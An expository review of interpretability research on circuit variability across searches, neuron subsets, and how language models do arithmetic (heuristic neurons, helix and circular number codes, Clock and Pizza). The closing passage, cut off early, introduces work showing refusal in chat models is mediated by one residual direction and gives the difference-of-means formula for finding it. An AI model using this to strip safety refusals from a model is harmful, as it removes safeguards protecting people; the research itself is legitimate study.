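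Other search methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC normally examines the heads in a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. When Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled that order, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. With another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when circuits only had to rank the right name higher, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from requiring the circuit to reproduce so little of what the model does.

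### What the existence theorem assumes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also presents a theorem meant to explain why several circuits with little overlap should exist. The theorem treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits. It assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly equal total contributions on every prompt, and that the logits of any circuit under consideration stay close to the full model's. These assumptions imply that both circuits give the model's answers, but they already include the redundancy that the theorem is supposed to explain.

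The proof includes a counting argument that tries to supply the two matching sets. It rounds each circuit's contributions to the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ. If there are more circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must round to the same point and so have similar effects. For circuits with s edges, this happens when

(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

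where E is the number of edges in the model, B is the largest contribution one edge can make, and D is how many output values the comparison covers. There is at least one such value for each prompt. Guaranteeing that the two circuits also have little overlap requires even more circuits.

The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP layer. For GPT-2 small, that gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The right-hand side of the condition is at least 2ᴰ for D prompts, so the condition can't hold with 156 or more prompts. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, but Chen, Jin and colleagues don't show that the condition holds for it.

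Even if the counting argument did hold, it would show only that two circuits resemble each other. Two circuits that both fail at the task could also round to the same point. The argument needs a separate assumption about the logits to show that either circuit resembles the full model, so the case for multiple circuits depends on the experiments.

### Circuits the model may not use

A search might also build a working circuit from parts that the model normally uses for something else. The smallest circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues found for the IOI task may be an example. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. By itself, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

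This is surprising because, in the intact model, head 10.7 lowers the right name's score. The likely explanation is that the circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs. Without them, the head can't select a name to attend to, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence and lower the score of every name there. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the wrong name's score would fall further. That would be enough to pass a test that compares only the two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

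The full model doesn't depend on this route. The three edges form a chain, so cutting any one breaks the chain, yet accuracy stays at 99.8 per cent or higher. Cutting any two reduces accuracy to about 31 per cent. Since the first cut has already broken the chain, the second must reduce accuracy by disrupting other computations that use the same edges.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the full task. It did find accurate circuits when every sentence had the names in the same order, and they conclude that no edge is indispensable. But fixing the order makes the task much easier. If the right name is always first, a circuit can get every answer right by outputting the name that comes first, and such a circuit may have little to do with how the model handles both orders.

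Search can even find useful circuits in networks that nobody has trained. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took image classifiers with random weights and never changed a single weight. They gave each weight a score s, kept the highest-scoring fraction in each layer, and repeatedly updated the scores:

s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

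Here w is the weight, Z is the output of the neuron it comes from, I is the total input to the neuron it feeds, L is the loss and α is the step size. A weight's score rises if including it would push the next neuron's input in a direction that reduces the loss, so a discarded weight can return. One large random network contained a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a trained 34-layer network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

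They explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose q is the chance that a given subnetwork works well, and S is the number of subnetworks. The chance that none works is then roughly

(1 − q)ˢ

Even if q is tiny, this chance approaches zero as the network gets wider, because S grows so fast. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found something similar for translation. Their subnetworks had trained word vectors but otherwise random weights, and reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

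Chen, Jin and colleagues use a similar search, which also learns scores by gradient descent and then keeps or drops each connection. The search has a lot of freedom, since GPT-2 small has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. It has less freedom than the search in the random networks, where Ramanujan and colleagues could select individual weights rather than connections between whole components. The objection is also weaker for ACDC, which starts with the full model and tries to keep its output the same.

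Some common controls don't answer this objection, such as comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size or testing it on new examples. The subnetworks found in random networks also do better than random subnetworks of the same size, and they classify images that weren't used in the search.

A stronger control would run the same search on a model with the same architecture but random weights. If the search found equally accurate circuits there, their accuracy would be little evidence of what training had produced. Chen, Jin and colleagues don't report this control. Researchers can also remove the circuit from the full model and check whether this does more damage than removing a similar random set of edges. This tests whether the model needs the circuit's edges, but it can't establish that they do the same thing in the full model as in the isolated circuit. To test that, researchers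 need to compare the circuit's internal activity with the full model's on the same prompts.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closer to making that comparison. It tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

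If rare and common words used different mechanisms, a circuit found with rare words should work poorly on common ones. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
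| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Two searches using words from the same frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits found using words from different bands. On average, the circuits still worked nearly as well on the other conditions as on their own, but transfer was uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, while those found with more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The rarer-word circuits were larger, which probably explains some of the difference.

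In the larger models, the edges common to all five conditions weren't enough by themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, they kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. One would expect this if a step could use any of several connections and each search kept a slightly different selection of them.

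Another test took the edges specific to a band, which the paper defines as those found in only one condition, and added them to the common core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. But the 76-point gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, while another analysis in the paper finds that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test may have added every edge outside the core, including many shared by several bands, so the accuracy of whole circuits is better evidence.

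The residual streams of the circuits also resembled those of the full model, with a median similarity of at least 0.93 on a measure where 1 means the same geometry. In Pythia-1.4B, the common core contained all 25 heads that showed the standard attention pattern for copying repeated text. These results make it much less likely that the searches produced circuits that do the task in a way the full model doesn't.

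The researchers then used interchange interventions on the full models. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another, and checked whether the model now predicted the first run's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and using the same band for both runs made almost no difference. However, these results come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. If so, the swap shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but not that the model reached it in the same way.

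### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

A negative result like this is informative only if the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. To test this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads mainly damaged copying, while ablating MLP layers mainly damaged the memorised answers.

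The same circuit search separated the rules in these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, and circuits for different rules by 21 per cent. Adding the edges specific to one rule to the shared core did not help with the other rule.

This is a good control for whether rare and common words use different mechanisms, but it doesn't test whether the method can detect two mechanisms that give the same answer to the same prompt. The two rules applied to different prompts and gave different answers, so neither could back up the other.

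The tests could also miss small differences. Depending on the model, an own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the transfer test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The test found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation. But the three largest models could barely do the task under zero ablation, so there was little performance left to compare. The researchers also ran only three searches per condition, and they recommend at least five for the two largest models.

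A smaller replication used sentences in which the verb must agree with a distant subject. Circuits again transferred well between word-frequency bands, and only in Pythia-410M did they perform reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. The replication didn't include interchange interventions, so it gives less evidence about what the circuits compute.

### Competing mechanisms or samples of one

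Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has many competing mechanisms for one task, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that different circuits can be samples of the same mechanism. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. The results are compatible, because a search may keep either head of an OR pair (two heads where either one is enough) even if both do the same job.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists three reasons why circuits might vary: the search may be unstable, the model may contain several small circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, or it may have several independent routes. The paper finds direct support for the first two, but says that establishing the third would require targeted ablation of several circuits, which neither study did.

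For copying in Pythia, one mechanism with some interchangeable connections seems the better explanation, because the circuits transfer, share most of their important edges and behave internally like the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the evidence is inconclusive. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits suggest a shared mechanism, but nobody has swapped internal values between circuits A and B to see whether they compute the same things.

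Transfer can also hide differences between individual prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits traced for single IOI prompts fell into families by wording. The same head could keep its general role while carrying different information in different families. This is some evidence that the model doesn't process every IOI sentence exactly the same way, although a single procedure could also use different cues for different wordings.

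The result also depends on whether a circuit is tested as a set of components or as a set of connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search removed. In Pythia-1.4B, testing the common core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. A circuit that looks complete as a list of components may therefore lack most of the connections the task needs.

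### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

There are far too many possible thousand-edge circuits to test them all, but small groups of neurons can be tested exhaustively. Cammarata's essay for Goodfire reports that Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" when 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such an effect needs. Yavuz's experiments used smaller models and different neurons, so they don't test the original 18.

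One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz tested up to 11 such questions in each of three models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

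Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the answer.

Such pairs occurred in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory. A simple explanation is that the effects of replacing individual neurons add up, and the measured effects were close to additive. If the right answer leads by 2 logits and replacing any of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5, then replacing any five changes the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five.

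Disturbing either subset in these pairs is enough to lose the right answer, so each pair is more like an AND pair than an OR pair and isn't evidence of redundancy. Researchers would need a different test to find several ways of producing the answer.

A separate experiment by Yavuz shows why the replacement values matter. In a model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions made almost no difference. Their values were nearly constant across questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have shown this.

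### General components and particular neurons

Researchers may learn little about a particular task from a circuit, even if it recurs across searches. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. They then ablated the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples. The table gives the results for EAP-IG, which estimates each part's importance from gradients.

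| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit made up of these recurring parts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across a task's examples, but removing the circuit for one task damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Many of the shared parts were MLP layers that the model probably needs for almost everything. Circuits made of neurons mattered much more for their own task than for others, but very few neurons recurred across that task's examples.

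A second search method, RelP, showed the same contrast but identified different parts. For the same task, the component-level circuits found by RelP and EAP-IG overlapped by only 23 per cent, while those EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Agreement between repeated runs of one method may therefore reflect the method's biases as much as the model's mechanism.

Many narrow heuristics, each covering a few examples, would explain the low reuse of neurons, but a single algorithm could also produce it. For example, a procedure that copies names might use different neurons for Mary and for John at the same step. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know what the changing neurons compute, which they can't learn by counting how often those neurons recur.

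Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, removing these components hurt performance on their own task about as much as on other tasks, or less. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95 per cent of the models' accuracy, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

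## Arithmetic: many rules or one method

Researchers have examined what individual neurons compute when language models do arithmetic, but they still disagree about the overall method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models rely on a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a single method in which the model places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Both groups studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

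### Neurons for ranges, remainders and digits

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", each with one of the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, are needed for most prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers, they saw five kinds of pattern.

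| Heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number is even |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place, 2 in the units |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Promotes 0 in subtraction |
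| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons can identify the answer together even if none of them does so alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds 1 logit to every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for 130 to 160, and a third does so for every number ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gains 3 logits, and no other number gains more than 2. In the real model, many more neurons make small contributions of this kind. Others respond to only one of the two operands and mostly supply information to later layers.

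Nikankin and colleagues tested whether each neuron fitted a rule by comparing the prompts that activated the neuron most with the prompts to which the rule applies. They assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60 per cent matched. For each operation, 91 per cent of the important neurons fitted at least one rule. This standard is fairly lenient, because the rules include many overlapping ranges and a neuron can match several.

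The ablation tests are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts the heuristic applied to, and by less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other heuristics that support the same answer, and partly to neurons that don't respond to some of the prompts they should cover.

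For each prompt, the researchers also ablated neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true at every training checkpoint they examined, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

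These results show that a neuron's label helps predict the prompts on which that neuron matters, but not that the neurons work independently. If a group of neurons together encoded one quantity, such as the sum, each neuron would still be most active for certain sums and would matter most on those prompts.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A collection of narrow rules might depend on how a problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models by writing the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a small group that was important in all of them.

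For addition and subtraction, the researchers took between 100 and 500 neurons per layer from each of the three rankings and kept only those common to all three. They replaced the other neurons in the late layers with their averages and left attention and the earlier layers intact. This nearly restored normal performance. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

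The models sometimes solved a calculation in one format and got it wrong in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states of activity.

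The rescue shows that the late neurons carry information in a compatible form, but it does less to explain why the original run failed. Both runs contain the same numbers, so the copied activations may already include the finished answer. The failure could have begun earlier, for example if attention heads did not bring the right numbers to the last position.

Naganna and colleagues also classified the shared neurons with the scheme from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Only 31 per cent received exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats, although the labels for any two formats overlapped by about 75 per cent. The neurons are evidently reusable but respond somewhat differently in different contexts. Their reuse across formats doesn't show whether they apply separate rules or jointly represent a sum.

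### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities provides clearer evidence of heuristics because the possible shortcuts make different predictions. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m properly, a model has to combine each number with its unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, express the correct comparison as

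margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers is 1.96 (using logarithms to base 10) and the difference between the units is −2. The margin is therefore −0.04, and 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Across seven models, accuracy fell sharply when the margin was near zero. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to each model's preference for one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion parameters). Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

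| Information used to predict the preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Number and unit differences, in coarse steps | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Exact number and unit differences | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Both lengths on a shared scale, in coarse steps | 71.3% | 2.7% |
| Both lengths on a shared scale, exact | 69.2% | 3.5% |
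| The correct margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |

In close cases, the model's answers depend largely on which number and which unit are larger. A cue that ignores how much larger they are will often be wrong when one quantity has the larger number and the other has the larger unit. In a further test, changing the parts of the residual stream aligned with the number and unit differences shifted the answer more effectively than changing the variables in the rival accounts.

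Because the formulas are linear, they would also fit poorly if the model compared the lengths on a shared scale and switched abruptly from one answer to the other. But a model that did this accurately would get close comparisons right, and these models often get them wrong. Together, the errors and interventions are good evidence that the models use heuristics.

Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if using it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By this definition, the exact difference between the numbers and the exact difference between the units are both heuristics, yet adding them gives the correct margin every time. The parts of a unified algorithm can therefore count as heuristics when considered separately. Qwen differs from such an algorithm because it combines the parts too coarsely to give reliable answers.

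### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers. In the residual stream of GPT-J, they found that the numbers from 0 to 99 fit a combination of one straight line and four circles:

a → [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the circle's period, the number of steps it takes to go once around. For example, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position on the circle with period 10. A circle and a line together make a helix, like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

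Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, like moving a clock's hour hand forward three hours. On a circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14.

To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the residual stream for a number a with the best-fitting point on the helix. They inserted this point into a run on a different addition problem and measured how much it raised the logit of the answer for a. At the best layer, the original residual stream raised that logit by 8.34 and the helix point raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical compression of the same size (nine dimensions) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Ablating the helix hurt the model's performance about as much as ablating the number's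 entire residual stream.

They then traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted combinations of waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the actual inputs.

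The account has a gap at the most important step. Rotating one number by another requires an operation such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J does this. The helix for the sum also explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and they accept that rotation may be "one method of an ensemble". For multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, a helix captured less of the relevant information than the standard compression did.

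Kantamneni and Tegmark also investigated why a model might use circles when numbers already lie almost on a line. A straight line explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in part of GPT-J's number representation. But adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Small errors can confuse neighbouring numbers on a line, so the researchers interpret the circles as built-in redundancy that protects against such errors.

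### An addition module for numbers and months

When asked what month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle, where rotating halfway around would give the same answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons that carry out part of this calculation.

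Feucht and colleagues established this with interchange interventions. They trained a search for small parts of the residual stream that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input between prompts with over 95 per cent success. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. This places the addition in the layer 18 MLP.

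Copying the result from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" to an addition prompt, tended to produce 14. This worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes. The model gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so it must compute the ordinary sum before converting it to a month.

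The same mechanism handles weekdays and hours, and it relies mostly on 28 neurons, which make up 0.2 per cent of their MLP layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The model therefore has little effective backup for these neurons, at least under zero ablation.

Each neuron's activity repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period each push the residual stream in a particular direction on the circle for that period, and their combined push points to the sum. Goodfire, the company that did the research, works through 6 + 8 as an example in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

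| Period of circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4, because 14 leaves remainder 4 |

These three positions show only that the sum ends in 4. To distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, the model needs a circle with a longer period. The circle with period 100 places the sum at 14, and in principle that circle alone is enough to identify any sum below 100.

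The smaller circles may be useful because positions on the large circle are hard to tell apart. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on a circle with period 100, but 180 degrees apart on one with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough sum with an exact last digit, which would also fit a large, imprecise circle supported by a smaller one.

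Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the sum to a new position on all the relevant circles, but they had to make the signal ten times its normal size, which suggests that other information also influences the answer. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers also did not determine how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model.

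### Clock and Pizza

Small networks trained only to add make it easier to examine how circles combine. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. They used 59, so 30 + 40 gives 11. Networks with ordinary attention often learned the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that language models do the same.

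Networks whose attention gave equal weight to every position tended to learn a different method. They averaged the two points on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint from the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs sum to 4 on a 12-hour clock. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also sum to 4, is in the opposite direction from the centre. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

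The algorithms predict different logits for a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. On a clock face, 5 + 11 and 1 + 7 both have this problem, although their sums are different.

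In a typical network with equal attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits for each of three circles, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Each circle spaces the numbers differently, so two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues describe this as correcting errors by running several copies of the algorithm.

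As the strength of attention gradually increased, networks changed from Pizza to Clock. Those near the transition may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Many networks fitted neither description well. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers represented numbers in nearly perfect circles, and no more than 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

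### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. Their explanation draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify one number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

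This can't work exactly for addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron in the first layer responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, though they may be far apart in counting order because different circles have different spacings. Combining neurons from several circles then favours the one answer consistent with all of them.

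If m circles each contribute a wave, the logit for candidate k is

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the m circles

where n is the modulus and f is the circle's frequency. At the right answer every wave is at its peak, so the total is m. At a wrong answer the waves usually don't all peak together. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, the number needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n. The number of circles in trained networks followed this pattern over a wide range of n. Replacing individual neurons with fitted waves also left accuracy at 100 per cent in most of the networks tested.

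The result supports a shared description of networks that seemed to use different methods, but that description leaves out how a network combines the two inputs, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. They still make different errors when they have only one circle. Whether they count as one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

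### Heuristic or part of a circular code

A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 fits both accounts of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. In the account from Feucht and colleagues, it could be one of several neurons that together mark a position on the circle with period 10.

Many of the known heuristics are ambiguous in this way. For addition written in symbols, Naganna and colleagues assigned 2,304 labels to the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B, 1,404 of which referred to the result's digits or remainder. A circular code would produce many such labels, although some digit patterns involve the hundreds place and so need not repeat every 10 numbers. Under either account, ablating one of these neurons should reduce accuracy on the sums it responds to, so the original ablation tests can't distinguish between the two.

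If a range neuron responds only to position on a circle with period 100, it should be as active for results between 50 and 80 as for results between 150 and 180. If it is active only for the higher range, the model must use additional information. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers below 100 and found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers separately. The heuristic experiments used numbers up to 300, so part of the disagreement may come from the range of numbers tested.

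A code based on ten should mainly use periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues included remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 in their list, but dropped 12, 14 and everything from 16 upwards because no neurons matched, which implies that at least some neurons did match 7, 11 and 13. If ablating those neurons specifically damages addition, circles based on ten can't be the whole method. However, Feucht and colleagues found neurons with periods of 20 and 50 in a closely related model. Nikankin and colleagues may have missed such neurons because a broad wave doesn't look much like a rule about exact remainders.

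A stronger test would be to change the sum in the middle of the network and record what later neurons do. If they respond to the new sum, they are using a shared intermediate quantity. If they still respond to the original numbers, they are applying their own rules. The swaps between months and ordinary addition come close to this test, because the final answer usually follows the transferred sum. This is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B computes a sum that several tasks use, as one would expect from a unified algorithm.

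Some of the neurons that compute this sum still behave like incomplete rules. On the months task, one of the two parity neurons is active only when both inputs are even, although two odd inputs also give an even sum. This neuron looks like a heuristic with limited coverage when viewed alone, but it works with the others to help place the sum on a circle. The two descriptions are compatible, but only the circle description explains how the neurons' outputs combine into a quantity that the rest of the model can use.

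### What the errors suggest

A unified algorithm can fail when its parts are noisy, so wrong answers alone aren't evidence that a model uses heuristics instead. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. This pattern fits a circular code in which the last digit is right but the larger position is slightly wrong.

A failure to carry a 1 would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. They instead suspect the step that turns the sum into logits, because GPT-J also gives high logits to numbers 10 above and below the right answer.

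Llama's mistakes about months also suggest a failure at a late step. It answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, yet copying its internal result into an addition prompt can produce the correct sum, 30. Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of their interventions on months questions that the model got wrong. The main difficulty in those cases seems to be converting the sum to a month.

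Carrying may matter more when a model adds several numbers and writes the answer digit by digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes many off-by-one digit errors to a carry that the model represents as a continuous quantity. Noise can push that quantity over the threshold for the next digit. A check based on this account detected and corrected some of these errors while the model was running.

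The bag of heuristics explains errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrongly answered prompts had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than correctly answered ones, so a shortage of applicable rules does not seem to explain the errors. On the wrongly answered prompts, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, but this finding does not explain why the support is weaker.

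The circular accounts have a narrower scope, however. Feucht and colleagues tested only problems based on addition, while Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations and found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Multiplication also needed 20 attention heads, while each of the other operations needed six. A model could therefore use a shared method for addition and different methods, or looser collections of heuristics, for the rest of arithmetic.

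## Refusal and the evidence for a single controlling direction

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal looks like an exception to the pattern of backups and parallel routes, because removing a single direction from the residual stream largely eliminates it and the rest of the network does not compensate.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction, r, as a difference of averages:

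r = average stream on harmful requests − average stream on harmless requests

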